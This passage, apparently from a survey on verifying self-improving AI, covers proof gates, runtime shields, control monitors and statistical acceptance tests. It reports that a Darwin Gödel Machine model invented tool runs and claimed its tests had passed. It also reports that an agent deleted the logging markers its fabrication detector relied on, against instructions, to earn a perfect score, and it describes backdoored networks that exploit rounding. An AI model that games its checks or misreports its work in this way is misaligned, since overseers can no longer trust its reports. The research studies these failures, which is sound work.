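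The main track of the July 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe had 3,373 problems. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved that the network had the required property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters, in artificial test problems, to 138 million, for recognising images. The properties included robustness, limits on how badly a predicted power-grid solution could break the grid's constraints, and requirements that a larger input never produce a smaller output. Second place went to Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

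The properties people prove about large networks tend to be narrow. Some of the problems set for the largest network involve changes to only a few pixels. In another set, the task is to determine by proof whether a robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Provable robustness is also hard to combine with accuracy. One network, trained to make robustness proofs easier, classified 57% of its test images correctly, but it was both correct and provably robust on only 35% of them for pixel changes of up to about 3% of the brightness range.

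Verification of language models is at an earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different words, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. For one small limit on how much the input could change, the method certified 85.4% of the cases tried in the first layer, compared with 8.5% for plain interval bounds. The proofs do not cover the text the model writes.

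Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner had one such case, and a tool called Agate had 955, many of them caused by a late bug. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every claim that a property holds, which would remove the need to trust the verifier.

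A theorem about a trained network holds only for its particular parameters. The proof about the spillway controller remained valid after every retraining because it applied to any forecast. A proof about the forecaster itself would stop applying when the forecaster was retrained each spring, and the gate would have to require a new one.

### When the computer rounds

Verifiers usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this difference. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove that no permitted change to it would alter the network's answer. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added tiny random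 changes until rounding errors made the network give a different answer on an image covered by the proof.

Better rounding inside the verifier only partly solves the problem, because the network still runs on a computer that rounds. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and may round it down to 2⁵³. When it does, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. The order of such operations can depend on the hardware, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

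Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden switch that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behavior. Such a network is harmless in exact arithmetic, so a correct proof about the ideal network will certify it, but the network gives wrong answers on the targeted machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

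Engineers can respond by proving properties of something closer to the code that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies tools that verify a network's program code, including its rounding. *TorchLean* (2026) runs and verifies a network from a single description written in the proof language Lean. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it meets the exact conditions when run with a specified version of the software.

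Rounding matters for self-modification because many improvements are meant only to make a system faster, but they can change how its results are rounded. If a system reorders its additions to suit a new processor, its parameters stay the same, but earlier proofs about it may no longer hold for what it computes.

### Properties nobody can write down

All the properties above compare numbers, and "gives good advice" can't be written as a comparison of that kind. One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, comes about as close to testing such a property as current methods allow. It uses two small networks that classify sentences, one of them trained on medical queries. Researchers took a sentence, generated rewordings that kept its meaning, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that the network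 gives every point in the box the right label.

Even this only approximates what people want. A patient may use a rewording that falls outside the box, and the box contains points that don't correspond to any sentence. The proof also covers only how the network labels the query. Whether the answer is good depends on the patient's illness, the available treatments and what the patient cares about, and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on a network's outputs.

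Engineers could have doctors rate the answers and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the ratings. With 34,500 independent cases, the engineers could bound to within one percentage point how often doctors would disapprove of answers to similar questions. But doctors sometimes approve of bad advice, and a system that trains on their approval will learn to get it whether or not the advice is right. Engineers can do better when answers are easier to check than to find, because they can check each answer without having to prove anything about the learner.

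## Checking the answers and actions of an unproved learner

A verified core can use an unproved learner if it can check what the learner produces. A program may be able to check an answer, such as a mathematical proof, before anyone relies on it. If the learner controls something, the core may be able to check whether an action could end in disaster, even if it can't check whether the action is the best one. For some tasks, such as forecasting rainfall thirty years ahead, no check is possible until it is too late to help.

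### Answers that a computer can check

Rabin's encryption scheme assumes that factoring a large number is hard, but proposed factors are easy to check. Suppose a neural network proposes two factors of a number *n*. The core multiplies them and accepts them only if their product is *n* and both are greater than 1, since otherwise the network could always pass by proposing 1 and *n*. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the core needs about a thousand attempts on average, but it never accepts a wrong answer.

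Mathematical proofs can also be much easier to check than to find. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous open problem asked whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours to find the proof. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into the proof language Lean and checking it. A similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. But anyone can run the check on the published files, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes, without reading the messages or trusting OpenAI.

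The check establishes the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be the theorem people had in mind. In January 2026, a participant in a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026) found the formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem that an earlier claim had reportedly used, and thought it was wrong. If he was right, a valid proof of that version would not have solved the real problem. An anonymous commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought this kind of mistake was more likely than a bug in Lean to cause false results.

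However, the checker itself sometimes has bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report. Until then, a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem (Lean, 2026). A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

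An unsound checker is especially dangerous when a learner is searching for anything the checker will accept. Human mathematicians rarely stumble on a kernel bug, because they are trying to prove something true. A learner rewarded for accepted proofs need not aim for truth, and it can get a false theorem accepted only through a bug. Running several independently written checkers makes bugs harder to exploit, but Kumar's example shows that it is still possible.

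### Programs that come with proofs

The physicist Max Tegmark wants to use this difference between finding and checking to make software safe. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes vericoding, in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker, which he said could be as short as 300 lines of Python, then confirms the proof. Tegmark would have the most powerful neural networks discover useful algorithms and write them as verified programs, and would then deploy the programs instead of the networks. In a self-improving system, the gate could require such a proof for every change to ordinary code, including the code that carries commands to the reservoir's spillway motor.

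Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this on 12,504 specifications in three verification languages in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). The AI systems succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Tegmark also reported a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on an easier task, in which the program already exists and the AI only has to get it verified. The 96% counts every problem that at least one of several models solved. The best single model solved about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

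Proofs in Lean have since become much easier to get. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, November 2026) tested whether eight AI agents could prove in Lean that 159 existing programs met their specifications. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73% of the programs correct, including 89% of the smaller ones and half of the larger ones. The older Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% with the same limit on tool use. The proofs treat the programs' arithmetic as exact, so they don't cover the rounding errors that can invalidate proofs about neural networks.

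Whole software projects are harder, because changing one part can break proofs about another. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-part projects. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but fully completed only 27 projects. In a few cases, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. The specifications allowed this because they did not require speed.

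A specification can omit more serious things than speed. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. When they reproduced an existing method for generating verified code, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard set of problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no stated condition on the result, because the method's instructions did not require one. The verifier had still confirmed other things, such as that the programs finish running. The researchers' own method required a specification of the result, but 11% to 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

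Having an AI write the specification doesn't yet solve this. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software problems. It fixed 85% of them unaided and 95% when the researchers supplied a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided, and only 56% of those specifications passed an audit. Most of the faulty ones covered only part of the required behaviour. Ye and colleagues also found several errors in specifications and reference programs that human reviewers had approved. So if a self-improving system writes the specifications for its own modifications, a gate that requires proofs may let through many changes that do the wrong thing.

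### Overriding dangerous actions

Vericoding can't produce a correct flood forecaster, because nobody can write a specification of tomorrow's weather. The reservoir's controller must also act on a forecast before anyone knows whether it was right. But the engineers can put a small proved program, called a shield, between the controller and the spillway motor. Before each command takes effect, the shield checks whether the command could lead to an overflow and, if so, replaces it with a safe one. A shield is a form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches an untrusted system as it runs and takes over before the system leaves a safe state.

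The shield reads the present water level, *h*, from a gauge and ignores the forecast. To judge what might happen next, it needs a world model. Suppose the engineers' model makes two assumptions about the river:

- With the spillway closed, the water rises by at most 0.5 metres in an hour.
- Over any period with the spillway open throughout, the water rises by at most 4 metres in total.

The top of the dam is at 100 metres, so as long as the water is no higher than 96, opening the spillway and leaving it open will prevent an overflow. The shield therefore lets the controller keep the spillway closed for the next hour only if

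*h* + 0.5 ≤ 96.

Otherwise it opens the spillway, whatever the controller has commanded.

Suppose that at one o'clock the gauge reads 95.3 metres. The retrained forecaster wrongly predicts that the water will fall to 93, so the controller commands the spillway to be closed. The shield adds 0.5 to the present level, gets 95.8, and allows the command. At two o'clock the water has reached 95.7 and the forecaster still predicts 93. This time the sum is 96.2, so the shield opens the spillway.

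The engineers can prove that the shield always prevents an overflow if the water starts no higher than 96 metres and the model is right. Whenever the spillway is closed, the shield has confirmed that the water can't pass 96 during that hour. Whenever it is open, the water was no higher than 96 when it last opened, or at the start if it has never been closed, and has risen by at most 4 metres since. In both cases the water stays at or below 100. Like the original theorem, this one holds for any forecaster, but it is about the water rather than the controller.

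But the theorem depends on the 4-metre figure. If heavy rain on melting snow can raise the water by 6 metres even with the spillway open, the shield may open it at 96 metres and the water will still reach 102. The engineers have as little data on such storms as the forecaster had, but their task is easier because they need only an upper limit and can choose a pessimistic one. If they assume 7 metres, the shield will start opening the spillway at 92.5 metres instead of 95.5, and the reservoir will store less water in ordinary years, or hardly any if the assumed figure is high enough.

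A faulty gauge or a jammed motor would also defeat the shield. If fully opening the spillway would flood a town downstream, the shield may have no safe command to fall back on. Shields suit systems with a simple action that is reliably safe, and many AI tasks have none. The Guaranteed Safe AI framework aims to prove limits on a system's effects using an explicit model of the world, and the reservoir's shield is a small example of this.

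A self-improving system could also weaken the shield by updating its assumptions. After several dry years, the system might re-estimate the largest possible rise using recent records and lower it from 4 metres to 3. The shield would then allow higher water, and its proof would still be valid.

### Proved rules around a learned score

One safeguard is to let the system tighten its rules by itself but require a person to approve any loosening. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, builds this into Antahkarana, a program that runs AI agents and controls what they can do. At the reservoir, the system could increase the assumed rise to 5 metres by itself, but would need a person's approval to lower it to 3.

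Antahkarana's main rule is that no action reaches the outside world without a single-use token. A part called the control ring issues each token only after approving that particular action. Soni modelled this arrangement as a simplified machine with 291 reachable states, and a checker examined every state and found none that allowed an action without a token. A checker that never reports a problem would have given the same result, so Soni deliberately broke the rules in other versions of the model. The checker caught each one, finding a way around the control ring in four steps.

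A second model covers the gate for self-modifications, which has 72 possible combinations of inputs. In all of them, the gate accepts a change only if the change brings a verified improvement, passes tests against deliberate attacks, and can be undone in one step. The new version's confidence in its own answers doesn't affect the gate's decision, and the system can't edit the gate's criteria.

Checking all the states proves that these rules hold for the simplified models, though not for the full program. Soni also replayed a million artificial records of the system's actions through the first model and found no differences. But that model leaves out the learned component whose risk scores the control ring uses to make decisions. If a harmful action gets a low score, the control ring approves it and issues a valid token without breaking any rule, as happened when a low forecast kept the spillway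 closed. Likewise, the proof about the gate assumes that a "verified improvement" is a real one, which depends on the tests.

Soni offers measurements for the learned parts. In one run, the changes the gate accepted raised a small model's accuracy from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a version that had become more confident without becoming more accurate. In another test, the control ring blocked all 432 attempts to make an agent take forbidden actions. If those attempts were a random sample of the attacks the system will face, the ring's true failure rate would be below about 0.7% with 95% confidence. But attackers don't choose at random, and they can keep trying until something works. Soni also acknowledges that all the results come from the system's own tests.

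Antahkarana's strictness rule treats blocking more actions as the cautious choice, a weakness that more testing would not remove. At the reservoir, a new rule that blocked the command "open" would count as stricter, so the system could adopt it without human approval if it passed the tests, and the valley might flood. Whether blocking an action is cautious depends on what happens when nobody takes it, so the strictness rule needs a world model too.

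### Forecasts and judgements that nobody can check in time

Suppose the valley's council asks the system to forecast rainfall in the 2060s and recommend a height for a new dam. Nobody can check the forecast before building, and no shield can raise the dam during a flood. If the forecast is too low, the dam will be too low, whatever the engineers have proved about the rest of the system. The forecaster's past record could support a PAC bound on its error rate, but only if the 2060s resemble the period the record covers.

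Judgements of value are even harder to check. The council might ask how much flood risk to accept in return for more water for farms. Forecasts can eventually be compared with the weather, but no future measurement will show whether the council struck the right balance. MIRI thought that specifying what makes an AI "friendly" was much harder than specifying security or ordinary safety, partly because it requires a lot of philosophy, which people do badly. A verified core can ensure that a person approves such decisions, or that the system takes only reversible steps, but it can't improve the judgement itself. If the system acts on a mistaken judgement, the outcome will reflect that mistake.

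### Questioning a stronger mind

A verifier can check some claims that at first seem beyond its ability. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposed checking advanced AI with interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier puts random questions to a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In one of Carlson's examples, the verifier is colour-blind and the prover claims that two wallets are different colours. The verifier repeatedly hides the wallets behind her back, swaps them or not at random, and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who can't see a difference has to guess, and the probability of guessing right in all *k* rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for twenty rounds.

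The same idea works for serious mathematics. Suppose the prover claims to know how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a long list of conditions. The verifier asks how many of those combinations set the first variable to true and how many set it to false. The two counts must add up to the claimed total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts is too. Following up on only one count could easily miss the lie, because that count might be true. The verifier therefore turns the conditions into a polynomial and, one variable at a time, asks about random numbers in place of "true" and "false". Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who starts with a lie almost always has to keep lying until the verifier reaches a question it can check directly.

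Carlson hoped that people could question the first generation of general AI in this way, and that each generation could then question the next. This requires a precise description of the property being checked, in a form one of these methods can handle. Carlson suggests assigning a prime number to each step in a robot's decision procedure and multiplying the primes along the path that leads to an action. In his example, the step "Is task ethical?" has the number 31, and one path gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Because 558 is divisible by 31, the verifier can tell that the path includes the ethical test. But the verifier learns nothing about how the robot decides what is ethical, and Carlson concedes that nobody can yet state ethical principles precisely enough to serve as axioms.

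He also suggests testing randomly chosen behaviours, which is much weaker than the wallet test, where a colour-blind prover has a 50% chance of failing each round. If one behaviour in a million is dangerous, a random check has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, and a hundred checks have only about a 0.01% chance. The counting method avoids this problem because one lie forces the prover to tell others, but an AI that behaves dangerously in one rare situation may behave safely in all others.

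A more workable suggestion is to check whether an AI's behaviour rules have been tampered with. The verifier keeps a reference copy of the rules and compares it with the copy in use. If the rules are programs of a restricted kind that read each input at most once, the verifier can turn both copies into polynomials and evaluate them at random points. If the copies behave differently, each comparison has at least a two-in-three chance of exposing the difference, so the chance that twenty comparisons all miss it is less than one in three billion. In Carlson's version the prover evaluates the polynomials, so a dishonest prover could report matching values, but the verifier can evaluate them quickly enough itself. This could help to show that a self-improving system has kept its original rules, provided that those rules are in a short program and not spread through the parameters of a neural network.

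## Statistical tests in place of proofs for self-modification

A program can check whether a short set of rules has stayed the same, but it usually can't prove that a change has made a learning system better. Developers of self-improving systems therefore test each change and use the scores to decide whether to keep it.

### Keeping what scores well

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself in this way. The agent combines a language model, which never changes, with code that supplies the model's tools and organises its work. The researchers keep an archive of agents, starting with one. In each round, a fixed program picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The program tests the new version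 on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of real problems from software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains seem real because they carried over to tests the system had not used. For example, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

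Scores from the search were less reliable. During the Polyglot run, the program tested agents on at most 50 tasks, and the best agent scored 38.0% on those, about seven points more than on the full test. The first agent scored almost the same on both. The best agent's search score was probably partly luck, because it was the highest of 80 noisy scores.

The archive also accepts agents that score worse than their parents. This turned out to be useful, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had lower scores than their parents. A rule requiring every new agent to improve would have ended that lineage. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

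Zhang and colleagues also saw an agent game its test. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool, including a report that the software had passed its tests, without running anything. The researchers set the system to reduce these fabrications. The agent's code put markers in the log at each real use of a tool, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model had made up a tool use. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector from the agent because gaming was more frequent when they didn't, but the agent could still edit the code that produced the markers.

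The agent could not change the rules for running the archive. Some other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, make the modification procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### A budget for false acceptances

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues adds a guarantee about the whole series of changes. Its designers choose a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and the gate handles the *k*th candidate as follows:

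1. It freezes the candidate, the current version, the score and the rule for drawing test tasks.
2. It reserves part of the budget, α*ₖ*, before seeing any results. That part stays spent even if the test fails or the computer crashes.
3. It runs both versions on the same freshly drawn tasks and records the difference in score on each.
4. It installs the candidate only if the evidence passes a threshold set by α*ₖ*, and otherwise keeps the current version.

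The gate can measure the evidence by betting on the candidate. It starts with one imaginary dollar and stakes, say, half of its money on the candidate at each task. The money grows by half if only the candidate solves the task, shrinks by half if only the current version does, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better than the current version, these bets don't make money on average, and by a theorem of Jean Ville the chance of ever reaching 1/α*ₖ* dollars is then at most α*ₖ*. So the gate accepts the candidate if the money reaches that amount, and it can check the total after any task.

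Let *F**ₖ* be the event that the gate falsely accepts the *k*th candidate. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ P(*F*₁) + P(*F*₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + …

One suitable choice is α*ₖ* = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)]. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] = 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), almost everything cancels when we add the levels up, and the first *K* of them come to

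δ · (1 − 1/(*K* + 1)),

which is always less than δ. The attempts don't have to be independent. This matters because each candidate depends on which earlier ones the gate accepted. By contrast, a gate that tested 40 useless candidates independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one, by the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's argument about accumulating risk.

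The thresholds rise quickly. With a budget of 5%, the gate accepts the first candidate at 40 dollars, the tenth at 2,200 and the fortieth at 32,800. A candidate that wins every bet can still reach these thresholds, after 10, 19 and 26 wins respectively, but small improvements become less likely to be accepted. In one setting, Wu and colleagues calculated that a modest but real improvement had a 29% chance of being accepted within 512 observations at a fixed 5% level, and a chance of under 5% at the level for the tenth attempt.

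Their controlled experiment used a method that calculates the area under a curve by cutting the area into strips. The system could choose from seven settings for the number of strips, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved to within a given tolerance. Because there were only seven versions of the system, the researchers knew every true score and could recognise each false acceptance. They ran 2,000 trajectories of 40 rounds for each of two tolerances.

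At the looser tolerance, a simple gate that adopted any modification that did better on eight sampled problems made at least one false acceptance in 76.50% of the trajectories. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none, so its true rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But the final scores were close, at 75.82% and 77.66%, and the Statistical Gödel Machine needed nearly nine times as many comparisons. At the stricter tolerance, neither gate made a false acceptance, and both finished with the same score.

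The experiment also didn't show that the shared budget was necessary. A gate that tested each candidate separately at the 5% level made no false acceptances, used fewer comparisons and ended with a slightly higher score. In simulations with a different mix of candidates, the budget did cut the share of trajectories with a false acceptance from almost 4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and it accepted fewer real improvements. Forty rounds may be too few for the benefits of a lifetime budget to outweigh its drawbacks.

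One demonstration applied the gate to an image classifier during training. In 25,000 fresh comparisons, the first candidate corrected 3,941 of the current version's errors and made 954 new ones, so the gate installed it. The next candidate scored 0.4 percentage points better on the development images, but in the fresh comparison it corrected 401 errors and made 405 new ones, so the gate kept the current version.

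The guarantee holds only if the system can't change the gate. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data, the test itself and the record of used budget in a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite or bypass. Even a restart that set *k* back to 1 would let the system use the same budget twice. Engineers could put this gate in the verified core, like the Two-Gate rule, but they would also have to protect everything the evaluator relies on, including any markers in a log. Because the evaluator is protected, the system can't use this procedure to improve the way it judges improvements, and changing the evaluator needs a separate argument.

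### Limiting the share of bad updates

An error budget that covers every false acceptance over a system's lifetime leaves little for each attempt. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the share of accepted updates that are bad. Its gate, TRUST, screens changes to the instructions, memory and workflow around a fixed language model.

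Suppose the gate has accepted *R* updates so far and tests the next at level α. TRUST counts α/(*R* + 1) against a total error budget *q*, so after nine acceptances a test at the 5% level uses 0.5%. If the gate falsely accepts the update, the final number of accepted updates will be at least *R* + 1, so this mistake adds at most 1/(*R* + 1) to the share of accepted updates that are bad. The chance of the mistake is at most α, so it adds at most α/(*R* + 1) to the expected share. These amounts never total more than *q*, so the expected share of bad updates is also at most *q*. A language model decides how much of the budget to use on each candidate, but the bound holds even if it chooses badly.

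Gao and colleagues tried several gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article; DROP, which tests reasoning about a passage of text; and APPS, which consists of programming problems. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran 30 rounds with five random seeds for each combination. These are the averages over the six combinations:

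| Gate | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (accepts any higher validation score) | 45.59% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE (separate 5% test for each candidate) | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding version | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14.3% | 24.8 |

TRUST reduced the share of useless or harmful updates from 45.59% to 2.78% and had the highest average gain. But the greedy gate finished only about one point behind on average, and beat TRUST in two of the six combinations, because it also accepted far more of the real improvements. Its mistakes were mostly recoverable. The researchers had planted weaknesses in the starting agent, such as an instruction to answer with the first title shown, which made large early gains easy to find.

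The version of the Statistical Gödel Machine in the table accepted only three updates in all its runs, and another version accepted none. The small sample size was a major reason. Each test used at most 40 tasks, and under the settings Gao and colleagues chose, Hoeffding's inequality requires a candidate to lead by about 32 percentage points in the first round and 47 in the tenth. By contrast, the image classifier's gate had 25,000 comparisons.

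TRUST's theorem is much weaker than its experimental results. It counts an update as bad only if the update lowers the true score by at least a chosen tolerance. With the main experiments' tolerance of ten points and budget *q* of 30%, it guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lose ten points or more. Three updates that each lost nine points would lower the score by 27 points without any counting as bad. Statisticians who study updates to medical software call this kind of decline bio-creep. When Gao and colleagues raised the tolerance to 15 points in one combination, 58% of the accepted updates brought no improvement. With a tolerance of zero, the gate accepted no updates.

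The theorem also depends on an assumption about reused data. In each round the gate draws its 40 tasks from the same pool of 200, so after ten rounds it has used about 89% of them at least once. The system sees results on those tasks before proposing later changes, so the changes may work better on them than on new tasks. Gao and colleagues assume that this inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than a fixed allowance, equivalent to two points in their main experiments. They don't give a way to estimate the right allowance from data. The inflation can be large. When a greedy gate reused just 20 examples, its validation score rose by 24 points while its score on new questions fell by two.

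A limit on the share of bad updates is suitable when later updates can repair the mistakes, but it offers little protection if a single bad update could be catastrophic.

### Whether a gate can accept changes forever

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate could keep accepting safe changes indefinitely while its total risk stayed bounded. Let *f**ₙ* be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th modification if it is unsafe, and *t**ₙ* the chance if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

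- *f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + … is finite.
- *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + … is infinite.

A gate that rejects everything meets the first condition, and one that accepts everything meets the second. Scrivens showed that a classifier, which sorts modifications into safe and unsafe by their features, has trouble meeting both if the two groups overlap. For each set of features, let ℓ be how many times more common it is among safe modifications than among unsafe ones. Then *t**ₙ* equals the average, over unsafe modifications, of ℓ for those the gate accepts and zero for the rest. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives

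*t**ₙ* ≤ *C* · *f**ₙ*ᵝ, with *C* = (average of ℓ*ᵃ*)^(1/*a*) and β = 1 − 1/*a*,

for any *a* above 1 that makes this average finite. Suppose the gate sees one number for each modification, and that this number follows one bell curve for safe modifications and another, one standard deviation away, for unsafe ones. Taking *a* = 3 gives *t**ₙ* ≤ 2.72 · *f**ₙ*^(2/3). If the risk falls as 1/*n*², the values of *t**ₙ* then add up to less than 10, however long the system runs.

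Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may meet both conditions if the risk falls very slowly, for example as 1/(*n* · ln² *n*), because the sum of the risks is then finite but the sum of *f**ₙ*ᵝ is not. For finite runs, though, he gives an upper limit on how many safe modifications a classifier can accept under any schedule. With the same two bell curves and a total risk of 1 spread over a million modifications, the limit is about 87 on average. A verifier that never accepts an unsafe modification and accepts half of the safe ones would accept 500,000.

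The figure of 87 depends heavily on how much information the gate has. If the curves are five standard deviations apart, the same formula gives about 597,000, which is more than the verifier accepts. If the overlap comes from noisy measurements, 25 independent measurements of each modification would separate the curves that far. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence in each test has a fixed limit of a certain kind, a gate with a lifetime budget will eventually stop accepting changes. They point out that a gate that gathers more evidence over time may avoid this.

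The experiments in Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), are consistent with this. Eighteen classifiers failed to meet the two conditions when judging changes to a small network that steers a simulated robot. On three other simulated robots, the safe and unsafe modifications were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so the classifiers had almost no basis for telling them apart. Scrivens also tested three other kinds of gate that ran the full safety simulation, and two of them accepted no unsafe modifications.

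### What the verifier's zero risk depends on

Scrivens's verifier starts with a version of the system that has passed its safety check by a margin *m*. For the robot, *m* is the smallest distance between its path and any obstacle. Suppose changing the parameters by a distance *d* can never move the path by more than *L* · *d*. The verifier then accepts any new version whose parameters lie within *r* = *m*/*L* of the original's. Such a version moves the path by less than *L* · *r* = *m*, so the robot can't hit an obstacle.

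The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that verifying beats classifying in general. The verifier is itself a yes-or-no rule. The inequality doesn't apply to it because the inequality requires safe and unsafe versions to overlap, and the ball of parameters around the original contains only safe ones. A classifier that learned to accept only versions in this ball would do just as well, but the verifier also gives a reason to believe that the ball is safe.

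That reason covers only the scenarios in the original check, which for the robot were 100 pairs of starting points and targets. It also depends on a correct value of *L*. Scrivens calculated provable values for networks with up to 17,408 parameters, but the proved balls are tiny. For a network with 240 parameters, the radius was 0.0021 using the provable value and 0.0262 using an estimate from random trials.

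In one experiment, the verifier accepted all 500 modifications without an error, but a gate that accepted everything would have had the same record. Those modifications were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge. A typical modification of the larger size would have been about 21 times the ball's radius away, so the verifier would have accepted almost none. Accepting many safe changes also doesn't guarantee much improvement. When Scrivens searched for the best version inside a single ball, performance rose by about 3%.

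A system can move beyond the ball by going to its edge, checking the new version there in full and drawing another ball around it. Its safety then depends on every check.

For larger models, Scrivens had to estimate *L*. He tested the verifier on GPT-2, adjusting 147,456 added parameters, and counted a modification as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was no more than twice its value after training. All 50 modifications he tested inside the ball met this limit, and he estimates that the verifier would accept 35% of modifications. If his estimate of *L* is too low, the proof of zero risk fails, and 50 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. A model can also predict text well and still write dangerous instructions.

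The companion paper extends the method to a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens says the experiment tests the mechanism, not whether the safety check is adequate. A simple check found no violations over 200 training steps, while a stricter one, with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, caught 20 violations that the simple check could not detect.

### Better by a declared score

Each of these guarantees concerns a score or check, and a set of cases, that someone chose. In the image experiment, for example, the guarantee was about accuracy on one pool of 49,968 images. Wu and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could make misalignment worse with each generation.

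At the reservoir, a Statistical Gödel Machine would probably have installed the same disastrous forecaster. If the declared score was average accuracy on days like those in the recent records, the new forecaster was better, and accepting it would have been correct by that standard.

The engineers could instead declare a score that counts only weeks when heavy rain falls on melting snow. Suppose one week in 500 meets that condition, and the gate again bets half its money each time. Even a forecaster that won every comparison would need ten such weeks to pass the first test, which would take about 96 years.

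## What computability theory rules out and what it leaves possible

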